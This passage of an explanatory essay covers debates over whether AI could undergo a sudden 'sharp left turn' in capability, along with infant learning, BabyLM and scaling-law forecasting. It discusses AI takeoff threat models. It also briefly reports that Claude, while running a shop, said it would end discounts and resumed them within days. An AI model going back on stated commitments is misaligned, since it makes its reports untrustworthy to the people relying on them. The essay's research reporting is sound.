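Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals affect the next generation in many ways besides their genes, including teaching, imitation, hormones in the womb and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. Since animals already had ways to pass on knowledge, Kulveit finds it odd that they didn't do much more of it if it was so valuable.

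Some of his examples are weak. A dam shelters young beavers but teaches them little. He also relies on mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain, yet monkeys are poor imitators, so having these neurons evidently isn't enough for good imitation. The experiments with chimpanzees and bumblebees are better evidence for his point. Both species can pass on a skill that no individual had managed to invent, so they had a way to pass on skills but lacked either a supply of skills worth passing on or the ability to improve them.

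Kulveit thinks the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when each person who held an idea began passing it to more than one other on average. In this account, culture became a second evolutionary search, much faster than biological evolution, and found fire, trade and symbolic language. He argues that nobody understands the cause well enough to rule out a similar discontinuity in AI. If the cause was a lucky discovery rather than a wider channel for passing on knowledge, Pope's comparison of computing budgets doesn't address it.

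### How much evidence the human leap provides

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, disputed the claim that evolution provides no evidence for a sudden leap in AI. He imagined a history in which civilisation had taken millions of years to develop through slow, steady gains. He argued that such a history would be evidence against a sudden leap, so our actual history must be at least some evidence for one.

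In a comment under Mowshowitz's response, Pope answered that such a world is nearly impossible. He argued that brains learn so much faster than genes change that a leap was almost certain once culture could accumulate, whether or not minds in general tend to leap. Putting his claim into Christiano's calculation raises the one-in-three chance to nearly one, so the odds hardly change.

The logic on both sides is sound, so the disagreement is about how sure we can be of Pope's explanation. If we think he is 80 per cent likely to be right, and that otherwise a leap would have happened only if minds naturally leap, then the human leap raises the odds that minds naturally leap by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. That is some evidence for a leap in AI, as Mowshowitz says, but very little. Kulveit's doubts about Pope's explanation would make the evidence somewhat stronger.

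Mowshowitz also thought Pope's conditions for a similar leap in AI were too strict. Pope had written that a developer would need to give an inner learning process billions of times as much optimisation as the outer one. Mowshowitz asked why billions were necessary, when the inner process might only need to be better at the relevant tasks. Pope replied that he was describing only a leap with the same cause as the human one, and that he had already acknowledged AI could take off quickly for other reasons.

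Mowshowitz thinks one of those other reasons looks a lot like culture. AI systems that do AI research, or collect data to train their successors, resemble people who work out how to teach their children. He sketched an agricultural age of millennia, an industrial age of centuries and an information age of decades, followed by a takeoff lasting a few years at most. The sequence is striking, but he chose the stages, and past accelerations don't show that there will be another.

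### Byrnes's three ingredients

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has described only one of the three things that make knowledge grow. People have to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and build on them without any fixed end. Byrnes thinks Pope is right that language models won't gain much from discovering transmission, because they already transmit ideas well, but that they could still gain a great deal from selecting ideas and building on them.

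Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data from outside. A program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero can do something similar in chess, because the rules determine who won. But people built most of mathematics before computer programs could check a proof. They relied on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. People can also apply it in law, business or military strategy, where nothing like the rules of chess can settle who is right.

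Pope answers that a system can teach itself only where it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It can then make many attempts, keep the best and train on them. He expects that in most fields the system's scores will eventually drift away from real quality and the improvement will stop. Byrnes agrees that self-teaching requires this gap, but replies that the ability to recognise good work can itself improve. People who spend years on mathematics get better at judging which ideas are promising, even without a proof checker.

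Byrnes rejects Pope's suggestion that the supply of new data will limit how quickly AI can advance, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement. They know which experiment to do and what its result means. He considers the objection that people make little progress in fields where they have to rely on discernment, and finds some truth in it, but most real research mixes discernment with experiment.

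Byrnes thought that the models publicly available when he wrote had very little ability to select ideas and build on them. He expects a future method to add this ability, probably over a couple of years rather than in a single training run. When a commenter predicted that capability would keep growing smoothly, Byrnes paraphrased him, uncharitably by his own account, as saying that there would never be a sharp left turn because there hadn't been one yet. Past smooth growth is indeed weak evidence about a method that nobody has used yet, but its novelty is no evidence that it will work suddenly.

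### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, provide evidence for both sides. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved about 12 per cent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, and that its reasoning model o1 solved about 74 per cent. This large gain came from a change in training rather than a much larger model. But the gain was concentrated in mathematics, science and programming, and human raters did not prefer answers from the early version of o1 on some writing tasks. Performance also tends to rise gradually during this kind of training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had gone from 16 to 71 per cent on the same contest over thousands of training steps.

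This training looks a little more like evolution than the methods Pope described, because a model may write 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then get a single reward, right or wrong. But 20,000 to one is far smaller than Pope's 1.2 billion to one. The training procedure can also reinforce the particular words that led to a right answer, while natural selection can't act directly on an animal's thoughts. Reasoning models therefore weaken Pope's claim that nobody would train an AI with a large inner loop, but their training doesn't reproduce the waste that made the human leap so large.

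### Memory and continual learning

The more obvious waste comes after training, when a language model can learn a good deal within one conversation but normally loses it at the end, much as an animal's learning dies with the animal. Kulveit pointed out that a new idea explained to GPT-4 in one conversation is not available to it in the next. If developers could combine what millions of copies learn each day, AI might gain something like the benefit people got from culture.

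This could recover only a limited amount of computation. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $2 billion going to running models for users and most of the rest to research and training. The forgotten conversations therefore used less than half as much computation as OpenAI was already using to improve its models, not thousands of times more. They might still be worth more than their computing cost suggests, because they contain news, corrections and the results of real work that no training text includes.

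Developers have begun to recover some of it. The simplest way is to have the AI system write notes that later sessions read, as many coding agents now do. This gives it something like writing, but the notes help only if the system selects them well and reliably acts on them. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month and gave it tools for keeping notes. When an employee questioned its generous discounts, Claude agreed and announced that it would end them, but it was offering them again within days.

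Other researchers try to change the model itself, which is called continual learning. In June 2025 a team at MIT described SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training material from a passage and then trains on that material. Its score on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from 33 to 47 per cent. But as the model trained on more passages, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones. The company Cursor had more practical success with the model that suggests code in its editor. In September 2025 it reported that it was updating the model several times a day from users' reactions, and that the new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The gain is useful, but it is limited to one skill and relies on users to select the good suggestions.

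These results show that AI systems can now carry some knowledge from one session to the next, so the lack of a channel is no longer the main obstacle. The argument therefore shifts to Byrnes's question of whether they add more good ideas than bad ones when nobody corrects them. Suppose a group of AI agents loses or corrupts 6 per cent of its useful knowledge in each round of work and adds 5 per cent. After a hundred rounds it has about 37 per cent of what it started with. If better judgement cuts the loss to 4 per cent, it ends up with about 2.7 times what it started with. A gradual improvement in judgement can therefore turn decline into growth, without any leap in the underlying model. The speed of that growth would depend on how long each round takes, which could be minutes for a computer program and years for a clinical trial.

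## What a child's development shows about learning machines

Every adult mind developed from a newborn's in about twenty years, with no further evolution. Turing (1950) proposed building an intelligent machine the same way, by making something like a child and educating it.

### Turing's child machine

Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty programmers as fast as he was would need fifty years:

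60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that a short program could imitate it. He expected educating the program to take about as much work as educating a child, which Hall puts at less than 1 per cent of the effort of programming the adult mind.

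Nobody would get the child program right the first time, so experimenters would teach one version, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this with evolution. The machine's design corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected experimenters to be faster than evolution, because survival is a slow test of merit and because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it.

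Turing taught a simple machine a few things by reward and punishment, but he saw that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem this way would have to guess the text and would be hit many times, once for each wrong guess. Teachers therefore need another channel, such as language. The training of language models fits this advice fairly well, because pretraining supplies an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning supplies a much smaller number of rewards.

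### How much a newborn knows

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with what she calls core knowledge, a few separate systems for understanding things like objects, places, numbers and other people's actions. Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things, on the assumption that they look longer at what surprises them. In 1992 Spelke and her colleagues reported that four-month-olds looked longer when a ball seemed to have fallen through a solid shelf.

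Babies can learn a good deal in four months, so studies of newborns are more informative. In 2009 Véronique Izard, Spelke and others played newborns, on average two days old, sequences of either 4 or 12 sounds. The babies looked longer at pictures when the number of objects matched the number of sounds. It is hard to see how they could have learned this in two days.

Other abilities seem to be missing at birth. If the middle of a moving rod is hidden behind a box, four-month-olds perceive one rod, but newborns respond as if they had seen two short pieces. Newly hatched chicks do better on a similar test, so evolution can build this ability into a brain. Human babies either learn it or develop it as their vision matures. Some findings have failed to replicate. A 2007 study found that nearly all infants preferred a helpful puppet to an unhelpful one, but when dozens of laboratories repeated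 the test with hundreds of infants, only about half chose the helper.

Machines provide some evidence that infants could learn part of what Spelke considers innate. In 2025 researchers at Meta trained a model to predict missing parts of ordinary videos, and it learned to tell physically possible events from impossible ones. Even a version trained on a single week of video, less time than a four-month-old has been awake, did better than chance. This weakens the argument that babies couldn't learn about objects from experience, though it doesn't show that they do.

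### A genome too small for the wiring

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human genome is too small to contain a list of the brain's connections.

The genome has about 3 billion letters of DNA. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits. The cortex has roughly 10¹⁰ neurons with perhaps 10⁴ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. To say which of 10¹⁰ neurons a connection leads to takes about 33 bits. A full list would therefore need

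10¹⁴ × 33 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 550,000 times as much as the genome holds.

A small animal's genome can be large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point out that the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection between them has about 90,000 entries. The worm's genome holds some 200 million bits.

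A genome of six billion bits could still give a human newborn substantial innate knowledge. It can contain rules instead of a list of connections, and a rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Six billion bits is also about three times Turing's estimate for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, although only part of the genome affects the brain. Zador himself thinks animals rely heavily on innate structure. They need it because a newborn that had to learn everything would probably be eaten before it learned enough to survive.

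### The genomic bottleneck experiments

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether a short set of rules can encode a specific skill, and not just a regular pattern of wiring. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can generate the large network one connection at a time.

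The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, adjusted the small network to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as it could, and used the small network to generate a new large network. They repeated this 500 times, then measured how well the large network did "at birth", before any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Score at birth | Score after ordinary training |
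|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten kinds | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random connections would score about 10 per cent on either task. On a video game where the player shoots down enemy ships, a network compressed roughly 3,500-fold still played almost perfectly before any further training.

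So a small genome can carry a good deal of skill. However, the compressed networks only started at a higher level than others and did not learn any faster. What they had inherited was also sometimes useless for a new task. A network generated to recognise digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random one. The genome from the photograph task did help with reading house numbers, as much as copying all the original connections, which took 92 times as many parameters.

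The human genome would have to compress the cortex's wiring roughly 160 times as much as the best of these results. Shuvaev and colleagues give one reason to think this is possible. In their scheme, the smallest workable genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks allow more compression. Their method has an advantage over evolution, because it writes what the large network has learned back into the genome.

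### Words heard and words read

Children and language models differ most in how much language they need. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research showing that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children handle grammar much as adults do.

Developers of the leading closed models no longer publish how much text they use, but the Chinese company Alibaba trained its open model Qwen3 (2025) on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, which is typical for English, that is 27 trillion words, and

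27 trillion ÷ 50 million = 540,000

so the model read about half a million times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. (This is close to the ratio of wiring to genome only by coincidence.)

The comparison is unfair to the model in one way, since the model learned over a hundred languages, several programming languages and a vast number of facts that no five-year-old knows. The comparison also leaves out everything the child sees. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10¹⁴ bytes to the brain, which is about as much data as 36 trillion tokens of text. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth also learn to talk. Turing made a similar point with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two but still got an education because she and her teacher found a way to communicate.

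### Training on a child's budget

Since 2023 a yearly competition called BabyLM has tested how much a model can learn from a childlike amount of language. Entrants get either 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual people score about 90 per cent.

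In their review of the competition and related experiments, Bazin and colleagues found that the best score was 81 per cent for models trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent for those trained on 100 million, so ten times as much language added only five points. Models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists argue about. One trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of these and barely beat chance at forming questions, which did not improve with training on up to 50 million words.

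Even the 86 per cent is generous. The same design achieved both of the best scores in 2024, when entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked. Its training text also included Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model that had been trained on far more text than any child encounters. The organisers have since limited the number of passes. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a model in this year's 100-million-word track may process at most a billion words, counting repeats. A child hears each sentence once but can remember it.

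Results in the competition have not improved steadily. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the main 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning design on the overall average. The only entry that learned from pictures as well as text did worse than the organisers' own models. Separate research presented at the workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were far worse than children at noticing when a speaker says too little or something irrelevant. This year's competition adds Dutch and Chinese. The best English grammar score posted in the 100-million-word track by early May was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

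The results also bear on Turing's idea of an education. Many entrants have tried arranging the text from easy to hard, as a school would, but orders chosen by people have not reliably helped. It also doesn't seem to matter much whether the text resembles what children hear. One model got the same grammar score after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as it did after training on the same amount of Wikipedia.

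BabyLM began partly as a test of Noam Chomsky's claim that children could not learn grammar from what they hear without some innate knowledge of language. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who helped to organise the competition, concluded from its first year that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a humanlike way. Bazin and colleagues reply that models have not refuted Chomsky, because they fail on the constructions his argument relies on. They add that this failure doesn't prove him right either, since a better general learner might succeed. On the published scores, both conclusions seem correct. Models can learn most ordinary grammar from as many words as a child hears, but nobody has shown that they can learn the difficult constructions in Chomsky's argument from the same amount.

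### One child's head-camera video

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues went further in 2024 by using the experience of a single child, an Australian boy called Sam. He wore a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of six and 25 months. The researchers had 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of his waking time, and transcripts of 37,500 things people said to him or near him. They trained a model to associate the words with the pictures that appeared at the same moment. They gave the model no knowledge of objects or language beforehand.

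To test the model, they gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from Sam's videos. It chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A much larger model that learned from 400 million captioned images scored only a little higher. Sam's model fell to 35 per cent when the pictures showed objects against a plain white background.

The experiment shows that a learner can pick up the meanings of some common words from a small part of one child's experience, without any of Spelke's core knowledge. But the model learned little besides names for visible things. It could match words with pictures, but it could not speak or build sentences. It also had help that babies don't get, because people had already divided the sound into written words. Sam's choices about where to look helped too, since Sam may already have known what was worth looking at.

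### What pretraining corresponds to

Language models train on half a million times as many words as a child hears. That makes them terrible learners if pretraining corresponds to childhood, but perhaps not if it corresponds to evolution, because a child also benefits from hundreds of millions of years of selection, which the word count doesn't include.

Byrnes's 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that engineers write and a lifetime to the whole of training, as Turing did. Byrnes expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves instead of leaving an automatic search to discover one. Such a search would take a great deal of computation, because it would have to run every candidate for long enough to see how well it learned, while researchers have already invented many learning algorithms by thinking about the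 problem. He allowed that automatic search might still adjust some details.

Language models fit his account only partly. Engineers wrote gradient descent, but a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation, called in-context learning, developed during pretraining without anyone programming it. This ability seems to require far more words than a child hears. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not do it reliably, and they cite evidence that the circuits it depends on form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 40 to 75 times what a five-year-old has heard. Children evidently get their ability to learn quickly from another source, most likely evolution, so pretraining partly plays the role for models that evolution played for children.

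Training also resembles evolution in that both can lose old abilities. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, compare a network moving down its error slope with a population moving across a fitness landscape. They point out that a network trained on a new task loses its skill at the old one, because nothing in the new training rewards keeping it. Selection likewise doesn't preserve abilities that have stopped being useful, which is why cave fish have lost their eyes. By contrast, a child can learn a new skill, such as playing the piano, without losing an old one, such as walking.

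Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejected both comparisons in a September 2025 interview. He said that animals learn by trying things and observing the results, whereas language models learn by imitating what people have written, a kind of learning not found in nature. He thought that understanding a squirrel would get researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. His account leaves out much of how children learn, since two-year-olds are already much better than chimpanzees at copying solutions.

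Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in October that animals are a poor model for AI because they start with so much built in. A zebra runs soon after birth, and it can't have learned to do so by trial and error. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate text from the internet, which Karpathy says makes "ghosts" rather than animals. He also called pretraining a "crappy" form of evolution. He thinks pretraining both gives a model knowledge and teaches it how to learn and solve problems, and he suspects that the model would be better off with less of the knowledge.

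Zador takes a similar view of animals, stating in lecture slides that animal learning is no better than machine learning. If so, animals only seem to learn quickly because they are born with so much already in place. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a good reason to doubt this in November 2025. He accepted that evolution might explain why people see and move so well. But people also learn mathematics and programming from relatively little data, and these are too recent for selection to have prepared us for them. He concluded that people have a better way of learning, and that current models generalise much worse than people do. He also said that pretraining has something in common with both childhood and evolution but differs greatly from each.

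### How the choice changes a forecast

Cotra's lifetime anchor, which starts from childhood, and her genome anchor, which starts from evolution, differ by a factor of 300,000 in the computation they require. The choice of starting point matters just as much for narrower questions, such as how much practice an AI system will need to become a competent bookkeeper if a person needs 2,000 hours.

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the company doesn't need to count the trillions of words, because developers have already trained the system on them. The system should then learn about as quickly as a person, in 2,000 hours, and one copy working day and night would finish in 12 weeks.

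If pretraining corresponds to childhood, it shows how inefficiently the system learns. At 540,000 times the human requirement, bookkeeping would take

2,000 × 540,000 ≈ 1.1 billion hours

or about 120,000 years for one copy. A million copies could do it in 45 days, but only if someone could build a realistic simulation for them to practise in, because no company has a billion hours of bookkeeping to learn from.

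If pretraining corresponds to neither, the ratio reveals nothing about bookkeeping, and the company will have to test the system on the job.

The second estimate is almost certainly far too high. BabyLM models learn most ordinary grammar from 100 million words, so the other 27 trillion must mainly teach other things, and dividing the total by the number of words a child hears exaggerates how inefficiently models learn. A 2024 test also provided direct evidence of fast learning. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. This supports the first estimate, but translation is close to what the model had practised in pretraining. A forecast for bookkeeping, or any other job,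 needs the same kind of test, with a person and an AI system learning something new from the same materials.

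## Whether the abilities of large AI models can be traced to smaller ones

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger AI model can't test whether it will be able to learn bookkeeping, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer can test only smaller models. A larger model usually shares their design but learns its parameters from scratch, so it doesn't inherit their skills. Tracing an ability to a smaller model therefore means finding a weaker form of the ability there, or some of its parts.

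### Scaling laws

Developers can forecast a model's loss well. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For each token in a text, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers average these losses over a large body of text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, and often write it as

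L(C) = E + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is the training computation in FLOP, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, a and b from smaller training runs. Figures that DeepMind published in 2022 imply that b is about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30 per cent of the loss above E.

The formula works well for moderate extrapolations, and not only for language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions that used at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, then trained five more models. Every loss came within 0.66 per cent of the forecast. Longer extrapolations are less reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports success across one order of magnitude, but over longer ranges small sampling errors grew until they dominated the forecast. Estimates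 of E varied widely, even though each used 128 runs.

We could predict a model's loss perfectly and still not know what it will be able to do. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability assigned to these tokens from one in a thousand to nearly one. The loss on them falls from 6.9 to almost nothing, but the average loss falls by only 0.00007, so nobody could see from the loss curve that the model had learned arithmetic.

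Two models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found that smaller models sometimes scored higher on a benchmark than larger ones with the same training loss. They suggest that the smaller models needed more training to reach that loss and generalised better as a result.

### Forecasting test scores

Several recent studies therefore try to forecast test scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, who worked at Apple, went straight from computation to accuracy with the formula

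−ln(Q) = A ÷ Cᵅ

where Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing, and A and α are constants for each test. Suppose α is 0.3 and a model scores 20 per cent. With a tenth of the computation it would have scored 4 per cent. With ten times as much it would score 45 per cent, and with a hundred times as much, 67 per cent. So a score can climb steeply over part of the range although the formula behind it has no jump.

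Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts were off by two percentage points on average and by at most 5.6 points, on primary-school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, methods that forecast the loss first and then converted it into a score had errors about three times as large, because the conversion magnified errors in the forecast loss.

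A test mixes easy and hard questions, which models begin to solve at different sizes. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance therefore had a series of small models answer every question 100 times, then grouped the questions by how the success rate changed with size. They extrapolated each group that showed a clear trend and used those groups to estimate the score on the whole test. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55 per cent. The method assumes that progress on the questions with a clear trend predicts progress on the rest. That may be reasonable for questions of the same type, but the assumption is weakest for questions that small models never solve.

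How far ahead such forecasts work depends on the size of the models used to make them. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how well the largest model in the public Pythia family, with 12 billion parameters, would solve mathematics problems, using only the results of models trained with less computation. Forecasts based on computation became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computation. The error then levelled off at about 10 per cent of the forecast quantity, the negative logarithm of the success rate.

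OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a larger gap in computation, a thousandfold. But Xu and colleagues point out that OpenAI fitted the forecast to only part of its set of programming problems, and Krajewski and colleagues note that models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are much less optimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Small changes in the experimental set-up could also change the pattern. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices.

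These results are compatible with Apple's. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models with one recipe and chose twelve popular tests, while Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider set of tasks and used the loss to make their forecasts. No single formula seems to fit every task, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to extrapolate from the records of past models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve.

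The published tests also cover only models trained with far less compute than the largest ones. Apple's biggest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within five points of chance, because such scores were too noisy to fit. Their fit therefore excludes the cases that worry forecasters most. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described tasks on which smaller models score near chance and larger models of the same family score well above it. They called these abilities emergent, and thought that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

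*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The last step looks like a leap partly because the largest model had 13 times as many parameters as the middle one, and nobody had tested a model between those two sizes.

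In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues, all of whom later worked on the Pythia forecasts, replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the twentieth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 tokens are right |
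|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the success rate on a whole 20-token answer rises from about 1 to about 36 per cent. Progress that looks steady when researchers give partial credit can therefore look like the sudden appearance of an ability when they count only perfect answers.

The reply explains many jumps, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so its user cares whether the whole answer is right. Forecasting is also still difficult. If a developer expects 95 per cent accuracy per token but could be wrong by two points either way, the forecast for a fully correct 20-token answer ranges from 23 to 54 per cent. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates substitute measures, which change more smoothly, to about four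 times the computation, but someone still has to convert them into the scores that matter.

Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. By Schaeffer's own count, about 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, still jumped under smoother scoring.

### Sudden changes inside a model

Some abilities appear suddenly during training, and researchers can see what changed. A language model contains attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens affect the prediction at each point. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned Mrs Dalloway and reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. These heads form within a short stretch of training, and the model's use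 of earlier text improves sharply at the same time.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs of each size that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do it, while some of the smaller models never did. In a run that succeeded, the probability of the right answer stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

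The researchers then took the attention patterns from the copy that had the ability and imposed them on the copy just before it. This let the earlier copy do most of the task, so it had been missing little more than the right attention pattern. That pattern required at least two heads, one to find the previous token and another to do the copying.

A simpler experiment suggests why such a pattern appears abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small model on a task in which each output depended on three of sixteen inputs. Finding only one or two of the three did not help the model, just as simpler functions did not help Avida's organisms when they earned no reward. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

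Delayed generalisation, which researchers call grokking, is another sudden change. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. One network learned all its training examples in under a thousand steps but still failed on new ones. It got those right only after nearly a million steps, long after someone watching the training score would have stopped.

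Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a similar network in 2023. It had learned to add by turning numbers into rotations, and the parts that did this had developed gradually while the network still scored poorly on new examples. The score jumped when the network lost what it had memorised. So an ability can develop steadily inside a model for a long time before it suddenly appears in test results.

### Skills as discrete units

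In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for why models' loss falls smoothly even if they learn skills in jumps. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, that the model learns these units in order of how often it needs them to predict the training text, and that this frequency follows a power law.

Suppose that text needs the most common skill most often, the second a quarter as often, the third a ninth, and the kth in proportion to 1/k². A model that has learned the first n skills still pays for the rest, and its remaining loss is proportional to

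1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + … ≈ 1/n

Learning ten times as many skills therefore leaves about a tenth of the loss, which is a smooth scaling law, even though the model gains each skill abruptly. Learning the 101st skill removes only about 1 per cent of the remaining loss, and a curve made of many such small drops looks smooth.

The account fits toy datasets that the researchers built to have this structure. For real language models, they tentatively found that the frequencies roughly followed the expected power law. But frequency may not be the only factor that determines when a skill is learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) accepts that skills are discrete but offers a rival "domino" account, in which learning one skill sets off the learning of the next. It argues that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under one simple training method.

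If Michaud and colleagues are right, a developer who knew how often predicting text requires each skill could forecast the order in which models learn those skills. It is easy to count the passages that require a particular fact about France, but nobody knows how to count the passages that require planning.

### Luck between training runs

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, which makes it hard to tell whether an ability appeared because the model was large enough or because the training run was lucky. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from 200 different random seeds at each size and tested whether they could add numbers longer than any in their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did this fairly well and a group that mostly failed.

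As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But suppose the share goes from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent over five sizes. Someone who trains one model of each size will see a few failures followed by a few successes, and probably conclude that the ability appears suddenly at a particular size.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure of error, so the split is not an artefact of strict scoring. They also found a real threshold, since no model with only one layer could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was. Above that threshold, whether a given run succeeded depended partly on chance.

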